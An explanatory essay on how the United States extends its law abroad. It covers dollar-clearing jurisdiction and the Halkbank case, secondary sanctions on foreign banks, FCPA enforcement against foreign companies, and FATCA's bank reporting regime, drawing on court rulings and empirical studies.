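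The law professor William Dodge argues that a case based only on dollar clearing breaks international law, and that American law doesn't permit it either. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Why the Indictment Against Halkbank Must Be Dismissed* sets out the argument, which has four premises:

1. International law lets a state make rules for foreigners' conduct abroad only if it has a genuine connection to that conduct.
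2. Clearing a dollar payment between foreigners, for a deal that begins and ends abroad, is not a genuine connection.
3. IEEPA lets the president restrict only transactions that involve people or property "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States".
4. American courts read statutes so as not to break international law, if the wording fairly allows it. They call this the *Charming Betsy* canon, after a Supreme Court case of 1804.

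IEEPA therefore does not give the president power to punish foreigners over clearing alone. Dodge adds that a president probably cannot break customary international law without express permission from Congress, which IEEPA does not give.

Nearly all the disagreement is about whether clearing is a genuine connection. Dodge finds that none of the six accepted bases for jurisdiction fits. Nationality and territory do not cover foreigners who acted abroad. Clearing has an effect in the United States, but jurisdiction on that basis requires a substantial effect, and a routine transfer does not disrupt the American financial system. The transfer may make American sanctions less effective in Iran, but that is an effect in Iran. Harm to Americans does not fit either, because the only harm to the New York banks is that their own government might punish them. Dodge calls relying on that harm bootstrapping,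 because the United States would be using a rule for its own nationals to create jurisdiction over everyone else. Clearing also does not threaten national security as espionage does, and it is not one of the crimes that any state may punish.

The best defence is that clearing is part of the offence and happens in New York. A person who posts a bomb across a border commits a crime in the country where it goes off, even if an innocent postman delivers it. Similarly, a foreign firm commits the offence of exporting a financial service to Iran by using an unwitting American bank. The *Lotus* court reasoned along these lines about the deaths on the Turkish ship. On this view the American government is relying on territorial jurisdiction, so the effect in the United States does not have to be substantial. Judge Berman's ruling against Zarrab supports this reading of the sanctions, though it did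 not settle the question of international law.

Abely and Anderson take no side, but they cite the scholar Patrick Terry's reply that clearing is too small a part of the business to justify American jurisdiction over the whole deal. This reply is strong when a company has simply agreed to a price in dollars and doesn't know which banks will handle the money. It is much weaker for BNP, which deliberately kept American banks uninformed so that they would do what their own law forbade. Dodge takes a similar view. He thinks international law would allow a charge of defrauding the American banks, because they are American nationals harmed by the fraud. That charge would still fail, because American courts have held that the bank fraud statute requires conduct in the United States.

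Customary international law depends on what states do, so other governments' reactions also matter. Dodge (2023), in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, gives weight to the fact that Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands did not protest against American export controls on chips. The French regulator's part in the BNP settlement does not show similar acceptance of jurisdiction based on dollar clearing, since a regulator can help settle a case without accepting the legal theory behind it. China has objected to such jurisdiction, though only briefly.

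Dodge is probably right about companies whose only link to the United States is that they invoice in dollars, but the American government has a respectable answer in cases of deliberate concealment. Even if Dodge's argument won in court, Congress could respond by amending IEEPA to cover foreigners who use American banks. Dodge accepts that Congress can override international law if it says so clearly.

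### Secondary sanctions

Cases based on dollar payments fall between primary and secondary sanctions. Primary sanctions prohibit dealings that involve the sanctioning state's own people, territory or goods. Secondary sanctions penalise foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party even when the deal has no connection to the sanctioning state. The American government treats the dollar cases as primary sanctions because American banks clear the payments, but some scholars class them as secondary because the aim is to control trade between two foreign countries.

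Suppose the wholesaler in Karachi pays in Chinese yuan through banks in Pakistan and China. No American bank takes part, so nobody has caused one to break the law. The United States can still tell Bank A to close the Karachi bank's correspondent account. It can also put the Karachi bank on OFAC's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which freezes whatever the bank owns in the United States and forbids Americans to deal with it.

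The United States is often on firmer legal ground when it closes a foreign bank's account than in currency-based cases, where it fines the bank for breaking American law, even though the underlying deal has less connection to the United States. When it closes an account, it is giving orders only to its own banks. Ruys and Ryngaert, in *Secondary Sanctions*, regard at least some secondary sanctions as legally doubtful, but they also point out, in a passage Dodge quotes, that most of them merely withdraw privileges. No foreigner has a right under international law to an account in New York. For the foreign bank, though, losing the account can be worse than the fine.

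The broadest recent use of this power is Executive Order 14114, which President Biden signed in December 2023 to stop foreign banks from supporting Russia's war in Ukraine. Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent U.S. Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions* (2024) explains that a foreign bank risks losing its correspondent accounts, or being put on OFAC's sanctions list, if it handles a "significant" transaction for Russia's military-industrial base. That includes payments for machine tools, bearings, chip-making equipment and other listed goods. The United States does not have to show that the transaction had any American connection or that the bank knew what the payment was for. OFAC advised banks to question their customers and get written assurances from them, but a careful bank that made an honest mistake would still be liable.

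In June 2024, OFAC widened the definition of Russia's military-industrial base to include everyone under its primary sanctions on Russia. From then on, a bank in Istanbul or Shanghai had to avoid dealing with almost all sanctioned Russians.

### Did the threat to banks work?

The order worked at first, even though the United States had not used it against any bank by late February 2024, two months after issuing it. In an interview for *Exclusive-Treasury says US warning to banks slows Russia financial flows*, by Psaledakis, Lawder and Shalal, deputy Treasury secretary Wally Adeyemo said that the flow of money between Russia and countries such as Turkey, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates had fallen significantly. Chief executives of large banks had asked for meetings to find out how to keep their access to the dollar. Adeyemo said this was because their Russian business was tiny compared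 with their dollar business. In the previous section's model, the cost of complying, C, was much smaller than the value of the market, V.

Adeyemo had an obvious interest in reporting success, but trade figures are consistent with his account. Turkish exports to Russia fell by about a third in early 2024. Traders told Reuters that Turkish banks were holding up payments for a wide range of exports and some payments for Russian oil, which the order did not explicitly target. China's trade with Russia also dropped sharply at first.

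Some companies then found other ways to make payments. GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership* reports that China's larger banks stopped accepting yuan payments from Russian companies in April 2024, and in May a growing number of Russian companies began making arrangements with smaller Chinese banks. China and Russia reportedly agreed to authorise special banks in their border regions. Some Chinese companies opened offices in Russia to take payment in roubles, and others used cryptocurrency through Hong Kong. By the second half of the year, trade between China and Russia had begun to recover.

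One would expect this if banks differ in how much they need dollars. A large Chinese bank with customers all over the world needs access to dollar payments through New York. A small regional bank that has few dollar customers, or was set up to trade with Russia, has little to lose. The threat therefore drove the biggest and cheapest banks out of the trade but left others willing to do it. Russian importers presumably paid more and waited longer, which was part of the aim. Adeyemo described the effect as "sand in the gears".

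Comparing figures from before and after the order cannot isolate its effect, because the United States, the EU and Britain were all tightening other sanctions at the same time. Econometric work on related measures gives some idea of what to expect. In *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, Jiao and Wei used records of individual Russian import and export transactions to study two events of 2022: the EU's removal of ten Russian banks from SWIFT, in two rounds, and the departure of Western banks from Russia. Because Russian firms used different banks, the researchers could compare firms whose bank had lost access with firms whose bank had not.

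After the first round, Russian imports from the EU and the United States fell by 24.2 per cent, and exports to them by 18.9 per cent. The second round, which included Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, cut imports by another 36.7 per cent and exports by 17.3 per cent. The departure of Western banks had the largest effect, cutting imports by 48.8 per cent. Much of the loss came from firms that stopped trading abroad altogether, especially in the second round, when the number of importers fell by 13.3 per cent.

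Russia's trade with non-Western countries fell less. China's exports to Russia fell by 4.6 per cent after the first round, while American exports fell by 53.1 per cent. Jiao and Wei traced part of the difference to currency. The financial sanctions had less effect where Russian firms and their partners switched to the yuan or other non-Western currencies. They found no sign that barter played a significant role.

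Yet the study also shows why a government would want to pressure banks. Western bans on trading particular goods did not reduce Russia's trade with non-Western countries, and even diverted trade to China and India, whereas financial sanctions did reduce it. Jiao and Wei did not test Executive Order 14114, and losing SWIFT is different from losing a correspondent account. But the order targeted the kind of yuan payments that had weakened the earlier measures. Switching currencies protects a bank that has no other need for dollars, but the order's early success suggests that it does not protect one that needs dollars for the rest of its business.

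### Halkbank and the price of a ceasefire

Halkbank, a bank owned by the Turkish state, is one of the few defendants that chose to fight the charges against them. American prosecutors charged it in October 2019 with helping Iran gain access to about $20 billion that Iran had earned by selling oil and gas to Turkey. The bank had allegedly bought gold for Iran, and faked food shipments to use a humanitarian exception to the sanctions. About $1 billion of the money had passed through accounts in the United States.

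Halkbank challenged the case on several grounds and kept losing. Judge Berman, who had also presided over Zarrab's case, held that the charges had enough of a domestic connection because money had passed through American accounts and the bank had allegedly made false statements to American officials. Dodge criticises the ruling for lumping all the charges together and ignoring international law. The bank then claimed immunity as part of the Turkish state. The Supreme Court rejected one version of that claim in 2023. An appeals court later rejected another, and the Supreme Court let that decision stand in October 2025. The case could then go to trial, which might have led a higher court to rule on currency-based jurisdiction.

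Instead, the two governments made a deal, which a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail described in March 2026. Turkish officials had proposed paying about $100 million when President Erdogan met President Trump in September 2025. Afterwards Erdogan said Trump had told him that "the Halkbank problem is finished for us". Under the March 2026 agreement, the bank paid nothing and admitted no crime. It promised not to make transactions that benefit Iran, and to hire an outside expert to review its compliance. Its shares rose 10 per cent in a day, the most the Istanbul exchange allows.

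Judge Berman asked the government to explain its deal with Halkbank. Bloomberg Law's *US Deal With Halkbank Questioned by Judge, Terror Victim Group* (2026) reports that he raised the objections of a group representing American victims of terrorism, who wanted to know why the bank would pay nothing. But American judges have very little power to reject such agreements. The accounting firm Ernst & Young finished its review in May and, according to Reuters' *Judge formally ends US prosecution of Turkey's Halkbank after Trump deal* (2026), found no failure to comply. On 17 June the judge dismissed the charges for good.

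In the Halkbank case, prosecutors said that diplomacy had affected the prosecution, something outsiders can usually only guess at. Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026) quotes their explanation that the agreement arose from efforts, in which Turkey took part, to arrange a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas. Doubts about the law may have played some role, but the government had won every important ruling, and a jury had already convicted one of Halkbank's senior managers over the same scheme.

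The case of Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese company Huawei, ended similarly. American prosecutors charged her over statements she made to a British bank in Hong Kong, alleging that they led the bank's American subsidiary to clear payments that broke the Iran sanctions. She spent nearly three years under house arrest in Canada before returning to China under an agreement that settled a dispute between the United States and China.

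Both defendants had a government behind them that could offer or withhold something the United States wanted. BNP, a private bank from an allied country, paid $8.97 billion, while Halkbank, accused of a scheme more than twice as large, paid less than Turkey had offered. A tobacco manufacturer in Mumbai or a plastics trader in Bangkok has no ceasefire to offer in exchange for leniency, so the Halkbank case is a poor guide to what would happen if such a firm ignored American sanctions. It is a better guide for state-owned companies and national champions, which have learned that they can benefit from holding out until their president meets the American president.

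The individuals in the case fared worse than the bank. American agents arrested Zarrab while he was on a trip to Disney World, and in 2017 they arrested Mehmet Hakan Atilla, Halkbank's deputy general manager, in New York. Atilla served most of a 32-month sentence. Zarrab pleaded guilty and testified against Atilla. He did not learn until July 2026 that he would not have to go back to prison, according to Law360's *USA v. Zarrab et al*.

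## How does the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act reach bribes paid abroad by foreign companies?

In 2014, the French engineering company Alstom agreed to pay the United States $772 million for violating the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA) through a bribery scheme. The act bars the companies and people it covers from offering foreign officials anything of value to win or keep business. Congress passed it after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, found that American companies had paid millions of dollars in such bribes.

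A foreign company doesn't come under the FCPA just by selling to Americans. It has to belong to one of three groups, which the judges set out in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Hoskins* (2018):

- Issuers: companies of any nationality that have registered securities in the United States or must file reports with the SEC.
- Domestic concerns: American companies and individuals.
- Anyone else who does something to further a bribe while in the United States.

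The law also covers the officers, employees and agents of these companies. It applies to foreign issuers only if they used American "interstate commerce" in connection with the bribe, but an email sent through the United States is enough, according to Mondaq's *DOJ and the SEC Issue Much Anticipated FCPA Guidance*.

Congress added the third group in 1998. Until then, prosecutors could charge foreign companies only if they were issuers. The change implemented the 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The treaty requires its members to make bribing foreign officials a crime and to help each other investigate it. All 38 OECD members and several other states have ratified it.

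Issuers must also keep accurate books and have internal controls that would catch improper payments. These accounting rules are easier to enforce than the ban on bribery, because the SEC can bring a civil case without proving that anyone intended to break them. *Policeman for the World* (Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, 2020) reports accounting violations in nearly 75 per cent of the corporate bribery cases for which it has data, and violations of the bribery ban in 63 per cent.

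### A bribe in Angola

Vester, a hypothetical Danish company, makes water pumps. To win a contract in Angola, it pays a consultant €2 million, and the consultant gives half to a minister. Vester's accountants record the €2 million as marketing. Everyone involved is Danish or Angolan, and the money goes from Copenhagen to Luanda in euros. Denmark can prosecute, but the FCPA does not apply, even if Vester sells thousands of pumps in Texas.

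If Vester's shares trade in New York, it is an issuer, so the false entry breaks the accounting rules whatever route the money took. The bribe itself is also an offence if, for example, a manager discussed it in an email that went through the United States.

Even if Vester has no American shares, it comes under the FCPA if its sales director agrees to the bribe in Miami, because its employee acted on American territory. If a subsidiary in Houston chooses the consultant, the subsidiary itself has broken the law as a domestic concern, and Vester is also liable if it acted as the subsidiary's agent.

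Suppose instead that nobody travels and Vester pays the bribe in dollars. The government has treated transfers through American correspondent accounts as acts in the United States since at least its case against the German company Siemens, which settled in 2008, according to Mondaq's *Second Edition of the DOJ/SEC FCPA Resource Guide*. This is a strained reading of a law about people who act "while in the territory of the United States". But foreign companies have usually settled, so the government has not had to prove its jurisdiction over them, as Global Anticorruption Blog's *Towards Truly Global Anticorruption Enforcement* points out.

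If Vester took its shares off the New York exchange, it would, on the wording of the law, remain an issuer until it had also ended its registration and its duty to file reports. Even then, prosecutors could charge it for bribes it paid while it was an issuer. Later bribes would fall outside the FCPA if Vester also kept its staff out of the United States, avoided dollars and left its American subsidiary out of the deal. Vester would lose access to American investors but keep its American customers. In this respect the FCPA is a weaker lever than a market-access condition, which binds a company for as long as it sells in the market.

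### Hoskins and the missing category

The prosecution of Lawrence Hoskins, a British executive at Alstom, tested how far prosecutors could go beyond the three groups. He worked in Paris, where he allegedly approved consultants who would bribe Indonesian officials to win a $118 million power-plant contract. The contract was for Alstom's subsidiary in Connecticut, where Frédéric Pierucci worked. Hoskins phoned and emailed colleagues in the United States but did not go there during the scheme.

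Prosecutors charged Hoskins with conspiring with the Americans and helping them. In 2018 the Second Circuit ruled that Congress had defined precisely whom the FCPA covered, and that prosecutors could not use the general law of conspiracy to add others. They could convict Hoskins under the FCPA only by proving that he was an agent of the American subsidiary.

Judge Lynch (2018), in *United States of America v. Pierucci (Hoskins)*, agreed with the ruling but called its result "perverse". A junior employee in Indonesia who passed on bribes for the American subsidiary could go to prison as its agent, while an executive of the foreign parent who ordered the bribes could not. He suggested Congress might want to reconsider the law.

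A jury convicted Hoskins in 2019, but the trial judge threw out the FCPA convictions. The Second Circuit upheld that decision in *United States v. Hoskins* (2022) because the evidence did not show that Hoskins was an agent working under the American subsidiary's control. The subsidiary had the final say on which consultants to hire, but it could not fire Hoskins, demote him or change his pay.

The court left Hoskins's money-laundering convictions in place, however, and the trial judge had sentenced him to 15 months in prison. The payments had gone from Connecticut to a consultant's account in Maryland and then to Indonesia, and the judge found enough evidence that Hoskins knew they would pass through the United States. A foreigner outside the FCPA's three groups may therefore still be guilty of another American crime over the same bribe.

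The *Hoskins* rulings bind only the federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. A trial court in Illinois has rejected the reasoning in the 2018 ruling, according to ArentFox Schiff's *What You Should Know About the Second Edition*. The government argues that the rulings do not limit the accounting rules, which apply to "any person".

### Why enforcement waited for a treaty

The United States hardly enforced the FCPA in its first two decades. Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the FCPA*, counts 40 cases from 1977 to 1996 and 428 from 1997 to 2016. The ten largest fines averaged less than $10 million in the first period and $484 million in the second.

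Brewster attributes this to competition. In the early years, Germany and Britain allowed their companies to bribe foreign officials and deduct the bribes from their taxes. Strict enforcement would have helped these foreign rivals win contracts over American companies, so presidents kept the support of business by bringing few cases and settling them for small sums. Meanwhile, they pressed other countries for a treaty. Once the OECD convention existed, prosecutors could pursue both American companies and their foreign competitors. Other governments stopped obstructing American cases and began helping to collect evidence.

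The timing fits this account only loosely. Christensen and colleagues counted enforcement actions against companies and found just 53 up to the end of 2004, followed by 284 by 2017. Actions against foreign companies rose from 4 to 97. The surge therefore came some eight years after the treaty, which is longer than a typical investigation takes. Several other changes came shortly before it:

- In 2004 an appeal court widened the definition of a bribe to include payments for things like lower customs duties.
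- Prosecutors began to use agreements that let a company pay a penalty and avoid a trial.
- New accounting laws made companies examine their internal controls, which led more of them to report their own bribes.

The convention does seem to have been necessary, though. Of the 101 actions against foreign companies, 99 were against companies from countries that had joined it. Foreign authorities helped in 53 of them, and about two-thirds of the agencies that helped came from the company's home country. That help matters most in accounting cases, which depend on a company's internal records.

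Other governments also had a self-interested reason to take part in American FCPA cases. According to *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*, they worried about ceding authority over their national champions to the United States, and several changed their criminal law to play a bigger role in the cases.

### Less bribery or less investment?

Christensen, Maffett and Rauter also examined whether the surge in enforcement changed where companies invest. They compared flows of foreign direct investment, which is money spent on building or buying businesses abroad, between pairs of countries from 2002 to 2012. After 2004, investment from convention countries in places with a high risk of corruption fell by about 2.9 per cent relative to the size of the investing country's economy, compared with investment from other countries and in places with a lower risk. This fall is consistent with the FCPA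 having an effect.

American investors did not cut back more than investors from other convention countries. Investment also fell by a similar amount whether or not the investors' home country enforced its own law against foreign bribery, which suggests that American enforcement caused the fall.

Something else might have affected investors from rich countries around 2005, so the researchers also compared non-American companies that shared a home country. Those with an American listing or a sizeable American business cut their capital spending in high-corruption countries by about 16 per cent more than those without. This is better evidence than the national figures, because both groups had the same home government and laws.

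Whether poor countries gained or lost depends on which investments disappeared. A mine that made money only because a minister sold the licence too cheaply may be no loss to the public, but a country does lose if an honest clinic operator stays away because it cannot afford the audits.

Some of the lost investment probably came from honest companies deterred by the cost of compliance. Companies whose structure makes good internal controls difficult reduced their spending by 26 per cent more than others. Companies under the FCPA also spent about 43 extra days checking businesses they wanted to buy in high-corruption countries. Honest companies bear these burdens too. But weak controls also make it easier for a local manager to pay a bribe unnoticed, so the 26 per cent figure does not measure how many honest investors left.

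The hopeful argument is that officials will stop asking for bribes if nobody can pay them. A company can refuse more convincingly when it faces prosecution at home, and honest investors might return once officials adapt. This would work only if the ban covered nearly every potential briber. Christensen and colleagues found that some countries outside the convention that had already been investing in corrupt places invested more there, but not enough to make up for the fall. They also cite Zeume's 2017 study of Britain's own anti-bribery law, which found that British companies opened fewer subsidiaries outside the OECD and that rivals with no British connection gained in value.

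The fall in investment is fairly well established, but the evidence that officials became more honest as a result is much weaker. The countries with the most at stake also play little part in the cases. In *FCPA Enforcement*, Stobwasser, Bleazard and colleagues (2026) mapped 82 criminal cases from April 2016 to January 2025. Thirty involved bribes in South America, 22 in sub-Saharan Africa and only 4 in Europe. Yet Christensen and colleagues, who studied cases against foreign companies, found that only 7.5 per cent of the foreign agencies that helped were from countries where the companies had paid the bribes.

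### Does the United States single out foreign companies?

In a 2019 report for the French prime minister, the member of parliament Raphaël Gauvain accused the United States of using its laws as a weapon in an economic war against the rest of the world, including its European allies. Nine of the ten largest FCPA settlements are with foreign companies, which on the surface gives the accusation some support.

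Luskin and Vuona (2026), in *Pattern or Paranoia*, tested it on the 82 criminal cases that Stobwasser and colleagues later mapped. The parent company was American in 42 and foreign in 40. The results were lopsided:

| Outcome | Cases | Mostly |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors brought no charges | 23 | American (78%) |
| Guilty plea by the parent or a subsidiary | 21 | Foreign (71%) |

Luskin and Vuona compared American and foreign companies with similar offences, histories and records of cooperation, and found no consistent difference in how prosecutors treated them. Foreign companies did worse overall mainly because they were less likely to report themselves and more likely to have broken the rules before. Luskin and Vuona suggest that American companies report themselves because the United States pays whistleblowers, who might otherwise report the bribe first, and not because American companies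 are more honest.

This is good evidence against Gauvain's charge, but most of the ratings for cooperation and seriousness came from the prosecutors themselves. If they rated foreign companies unfairly, that bias would appear in the comparison as a legitimate reason for a harsher penalty. The comparison also includes only companies already under investigation, so it cannot show whether prosecutors chose them fairly.

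Christensen and colleagues studied 6,488 multinationals and found that an American listing raised a foreign company's chance of an FCPA action by about 5 percentage points, compared with foreign companies that had no significant American ties. Being American raised the chance by 2.1 points against the same baseline. Foreign companies with American listings may have faced a somewhat higher risk than American ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

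### The 2025 pause and the cases since

On 10 February 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that halted most new FCPA cases for 180 days, arguing that "excessive, unpredictable" enforcement made American companies less competitive. The Justice Department lifted the pause early, on 9 June, when deputy attorney general Todd Blanche issued new guidelines. Under these, prosecutors should focus on bribery that involves drug cartels, harms American companies or threatens national security, rather than on routine business courtesies.

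Prosecutors went back to work, though on a smaller scale. Segall, Drew and Sawyer (2026), in *Anti-Corruption Enforcement and Compliance*, describe five corporate bribery cases between the guidelines and July 2026:

| Company | Based in | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty Mutual | United States | August 2025 | No charges; gave up $4.7 million in profits |
| Smartmatic | Britain | October 2025 | Indicted |
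| Comcel (TIGO Guatemala) | Guatemala | November 2025 | Deferred prosecution; paid over $118 million |
| Balt | France | March 2026 | No charges; gave up $1.2 million in profits |
| Scoular | United States | July 2026 | Deferred prosecution; agreed to pay $10 million |

In a deferred prosecution, the government files charges and drops them later if the company keeps its promises. Comcel paid members of Guatemala's Congress every month, partly with drug money. Its parent company, Millicom, reported possible bribery in 2015. Prosecutors closed the case in 2018 but reopened it after new evidence emerged in 2020. According to Pillsbury, the early report still cut the penalty by 50 per cent.

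The voting machine company Smartmatic is the first company in about 15 years to be indicted under the FCPA. Prosecutors allege that it paid more than $1 million to a Philippine election official. Smartmatic, which is also suing Fox News for $2.7 billion over false claims about the 2020 American election, has asked the court to dismiss the charges as vindictive and selective. If the case reaches trial, it could, unlike a settlement, produce a ruling on how the FCPA applies to a foreign company.

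Foreign companies have had the two harshest outcomes since the pause, but five cases with such different facts cannot prove bias. The guidelines are better evidence for the charge of favouritism, because a prosecutor who must give priority to bribery that harms American companies will tend to look at those companies' competitors. Blanche said in December 2025 that the department would act regardless of nationality. Article 5 of the OECD convention forbids governments to let "considerations of national economic interest" influence bribery cases, and Luskin and Vuona argue that Trump's order conflicts with it.

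The SEC has retreated further than the Justice Department. It brought no new FCPA cases in 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). In 2026 it closed long-running investigations of several companies, including the Indian drug maker Dr. Reddy's. It has since started two actions under the accounting rules, but neither involved bribery. The SEC's retreat may matter more than the new guidelines to a foreign company with American shares, because most past cases included accounting violations.

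If Brewster is right that other governments helped because the United States treated everyone alike, it could lose their cooperation through open favouritism. French prosecutors were still cooperating in March 2026, when they and American prosecutors coordinated the case against Balt, whose American executives had allegedly bribed a doctor at a French state hospital. But Britain, France and Switzerland had set up an anti-bribery task force without the United States in March 2025, a month after the pause began, though it had announced no joint cases by early 2026.

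## How did the United States get foreign banks to report their American customers?

To find hidden bank accounts, the United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in 2010, which puts a 30 per cent tax on the American investment income of foreign financial firms that refuse to report accounts owned by Americans. For 2018, 45,308 foreign banks, funds and other firms reported about 4.6 million such accounts, worth almost $4 trillion, as Johannesen, Reck and colleagues found in *The Offshore World According to FATCA* (2023).

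### Before 2010

The United States taxes its citizens on income from anywhere in the world, even if they live abroad. American banks and employers tell the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), how much they pay people in interest and wages, so leaving that income off a tax return is risky. Foreign banks generally had no such duty. Since the 1970s, Americans with more than $10,000 in foreign accounts have had to declare them, but the IRS could seldom check unless a whistleblower came forward or the agency obtained a summons for a bank's records.

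*Taking the Long Way Home*, by Hanlon, Maydew and Thornock, studies a form of tax evasion called round-tripping. An American sends money to a company in a tax haven, and the company uses it to buy American shares. The buyer appears to be foreign, and the real owner doesn't report the profits.

In 2008 the United States began taking legal action against individual banks it suspected of helping tax evaders. *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this and related measures led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth some $100 billion, and raised annual tax revenue by $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion. Many academics and policymakers thought this was too little.

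### How the 30 per cent tax works

FATCA applies to banks, custodians, investment funds, and some insurers and holding companies. To avoid the tax, a foreign firm has to do the following:

1. It registers with the IRS and works out which of its customers are American taxpayers.
2. If a foreign company or trust holds an account, the firm looks for Americans who own more than 10 per cent of it.
3. Every year it reports each American's name, address, taxpayer number, account number and balance, along with the interest, dividends, sale proceeds and other income that went into the account. It may leave out people with less than $50,000 at the firm, though many firms report them anyway.
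4. It withholds 30 per cent of certain payments to other financial firms that have refused to take part.

Firms that comply therefore help to punish those that do not. The tax also applies by default. The IRS's *FATCA information for U.S. financial institutions and entities* tells American payers to withhold 30 per cent of certain payments if they cannot document the foreign recipient's status, so the IRS does not have to discover that a bank has refused. In the earlier model, q, the chance of punishment, is close to 1 for a bank that openly refuses but much lower for one that registers and then omits a few valuable customers from its reports.

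Suppose Banque Orval, an invented bank in Luxembourg with $2 billion in assets, holds $1 billion of American securities that earn it $30 million a year. Its American customers bring in a profit of $1 million. Checking the nationality of all its customers would cost $2 million a year, and reporting the Americans another $0.5 million. Orval has four options:

| Option | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Report the American customers | $2.5 million |
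| Drop the American customers | $3 million ($2 million for checks, $1 million in lost profit) |
| Switch to securities elsewhere that earn half a percentage point less | $5 million |
| Refuse and accept the tax | $9 million (30 per cent of $30 million) |

Orval will report its customers. If they brought in only $0.2 million, it would do better to close their accounts.

The tax is harsher than it sounds because it applies to gross income. If Orval had borrowed the money to buy its American securities and paid $25 million a year in interest, its profit on them would be $5 million, and the $9 million tax would turn that into a loss of $4 million.

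Actual compliance costs are hard to measure. *The Long Arm of the U.S. Tax Law* (Belnap, Thornock and Williams, 2018) compared banks with property companies and other financial firms before and after FATCA took effect in each country. Banks' profits fell by 1.2 per cent of assets relative to the others. For Orval that would be $24 million a year, well over twice the tax it was trying to avoid. Costs that high would have given banks good reason not to comply, and their governments little reason to help the Americans. The estimate comes from an early draft and is probably too high, perhaps because low interest rates were reducing banks' profits in the same years.

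### From an American threat to a duty at home

In many countries, bank secrecy and privacy laws forbade banks to report their customers to a foreign tax authority. A bank could have to choose between paying the American tax and facing prosecution at home.

The United States got round this by making agreements with other governments. Under a Model 1 agreement, a government requires its banks to report American accounts to it, then passes the information to the IRS. Under a Model 2 agreement, the government directs its banks to report to the IRS themselves and removes any legal obstacles. In January 2013 only five countries had signed, and it was unclear whether others would. Ten years later, according to Johannesen, Reck and colleagues, 114 countries had agreements, 100 of them Model 1.

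Tax havens were more likely to sign than other countries and did so sooner, although secrecy was part of what they sold. Belnap and colleagues suggest that havens had more to lose. A 30 per cent tax on banks' American income is a national problem for a country whose main industry is finance, so its government has a strong reason to change its secrecy laws.

The agreements also gave the United States enforcement by foreign governments, which it could not have obtained alone. Luxembourg can inspect Orval's records and close its offices, while the United States cannot. Once Luxembourg's law requires reporting, Orval's managers have to answer to their own regulator, and even a bank with no American securities has to comply.

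Nearly all banks joined. Of 5,488 financial firms that Belnap and colleagues looked up on the IRS's list, only 18 had not registered. They had matched only a little over half of their sample by then, so the final rate may differ, but only a large difference would change this conclusion.

Banks that registered did not always send complete reports. In 2018, 37 per cent of the reported accounts, holding 26 per cent of the money, had no taxpayer number, which makes it hard for the IRS to match an account to a tax return. Nearly all of these accounts were in Model 1 countries, where the IRS had said it would not penalise banks over missing numbers until the 2020 tax year. By working through other governments, the United States could use their regulators but had less control over the quality of the reports.

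A state can make an intermediary enforce a rule on its customers if the intermediary knows who they are and would lose more by refusing than those customers are worth to it. The IRS may not know that an American has an account in Panama, but the bank does, and it probably earns far more from American markets than from that customer. The same reasoning could apply to a data centre that rents out computers. A state can also succeed without using its most severe threat. FATCA's 30 per cent tax was enough, even though the law leaves a bank's dollar accounts open. But this enforcement only works on people who keep using the intermediary, and some of the Americans with hidden accounts had other places to put their money.

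### Where the money went

De Simone, Lester and Markle (2020), in *Transparency and Tax Evasion*, looked for signs that Americans had stopped round-tripping. Because they could not observe hidden money directly, they compared investment in American shares from tax havens with investment from other countries, before and after FATCA. Investment from the havens fell by between $7.8 billion and $15.3 billion, depending on the method. The higher figure is a 21 per cent drop from 2012 to 2015. Investment from havens into the world as a whole fell by between $56.6 billion and $78.0 billion.

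The comparison assumes that FATCA did not affect investors from other countries. That is reasonable for a law about American taxpayers, but other governments were also putting pressure on the tax havens, so some of the money that left may have belonged to their own taxpayers.

Some evaders probably switched to property and art, which FATCA does not cover. *Good News and Bad News on Tax Evasion* (Andrews, 2019) describes the evidence for this. After 2012, house prices were about 4.2 per cent higher in countries that let foreigners buy freely than in countries that restrict them. Shipments of art to Geneva, which has a huge duty-free warehouse, grew faster than shipments to Swiss cantons without one. These results do not show that the buyers were American, so they are weaker evidence than the fall in share investment.

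Even a fall of $78 billion is only about 4 per cent of the nearly $2 trillion that Americans held in havens in 2018. The study of round-tripping counted only shares, but most of the money still seems to have stayed in the havens. Much of it may always have been legal. More than 60 per cent of Americans in the top 0.01 per cent by income have foreign accounts, and over half of that group hold them through partnerships, the usual legal form for investment funds.

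How much tax FATCA raises therefore depends mainly on whether people who kept their foreign accounts now declare the income. Johannesen, Reck and colleagues estimate that these accounts earn a taxable return of 3 to 6 per cent, or $120 billion to $240 billion a year on $4 trillion. If owners had been hiding a tenth of that income and now declare it, taxable income rises by $12 billion to $24 billion a year. The researchers consider the true share that was hidden highly uncertain.

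Studies of bank deposits also suggest that hiding money has become harder. Johannesen, Reck and colleagues cite three that found declines in offshore deposits after countries began sharing account information. *The Big Bang* (Ahrens and Bothner, 2019) estimates that household assets in havens were 67 per cent lower than they would have been without FATCA and the international system that followed it. That figure excludes assets held behind companies, so part of the fall could be households moving their money into them. *Has FATCA succeeded in reducing tax evasion through foreign accounts?* (De Simone and Stomberg, 2023) reviews this literature and calls the increase in the IRS's access to information "unprecedented", but notes that people still have ways to avoid the reports.

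### The standard the United States did not join

Other governments wanted the same information about their own taxpayers. The OECD drew up the Common Reporting Standard, under which countries exchange details every year of bank accounts held by each other's residents. If a French resident has an account in Singapore, the bank tells Singapore's tax authority, which tells France. Reporting is based on tax residence, so French citizens who live in Singapore do not have their accounts there reported to France.

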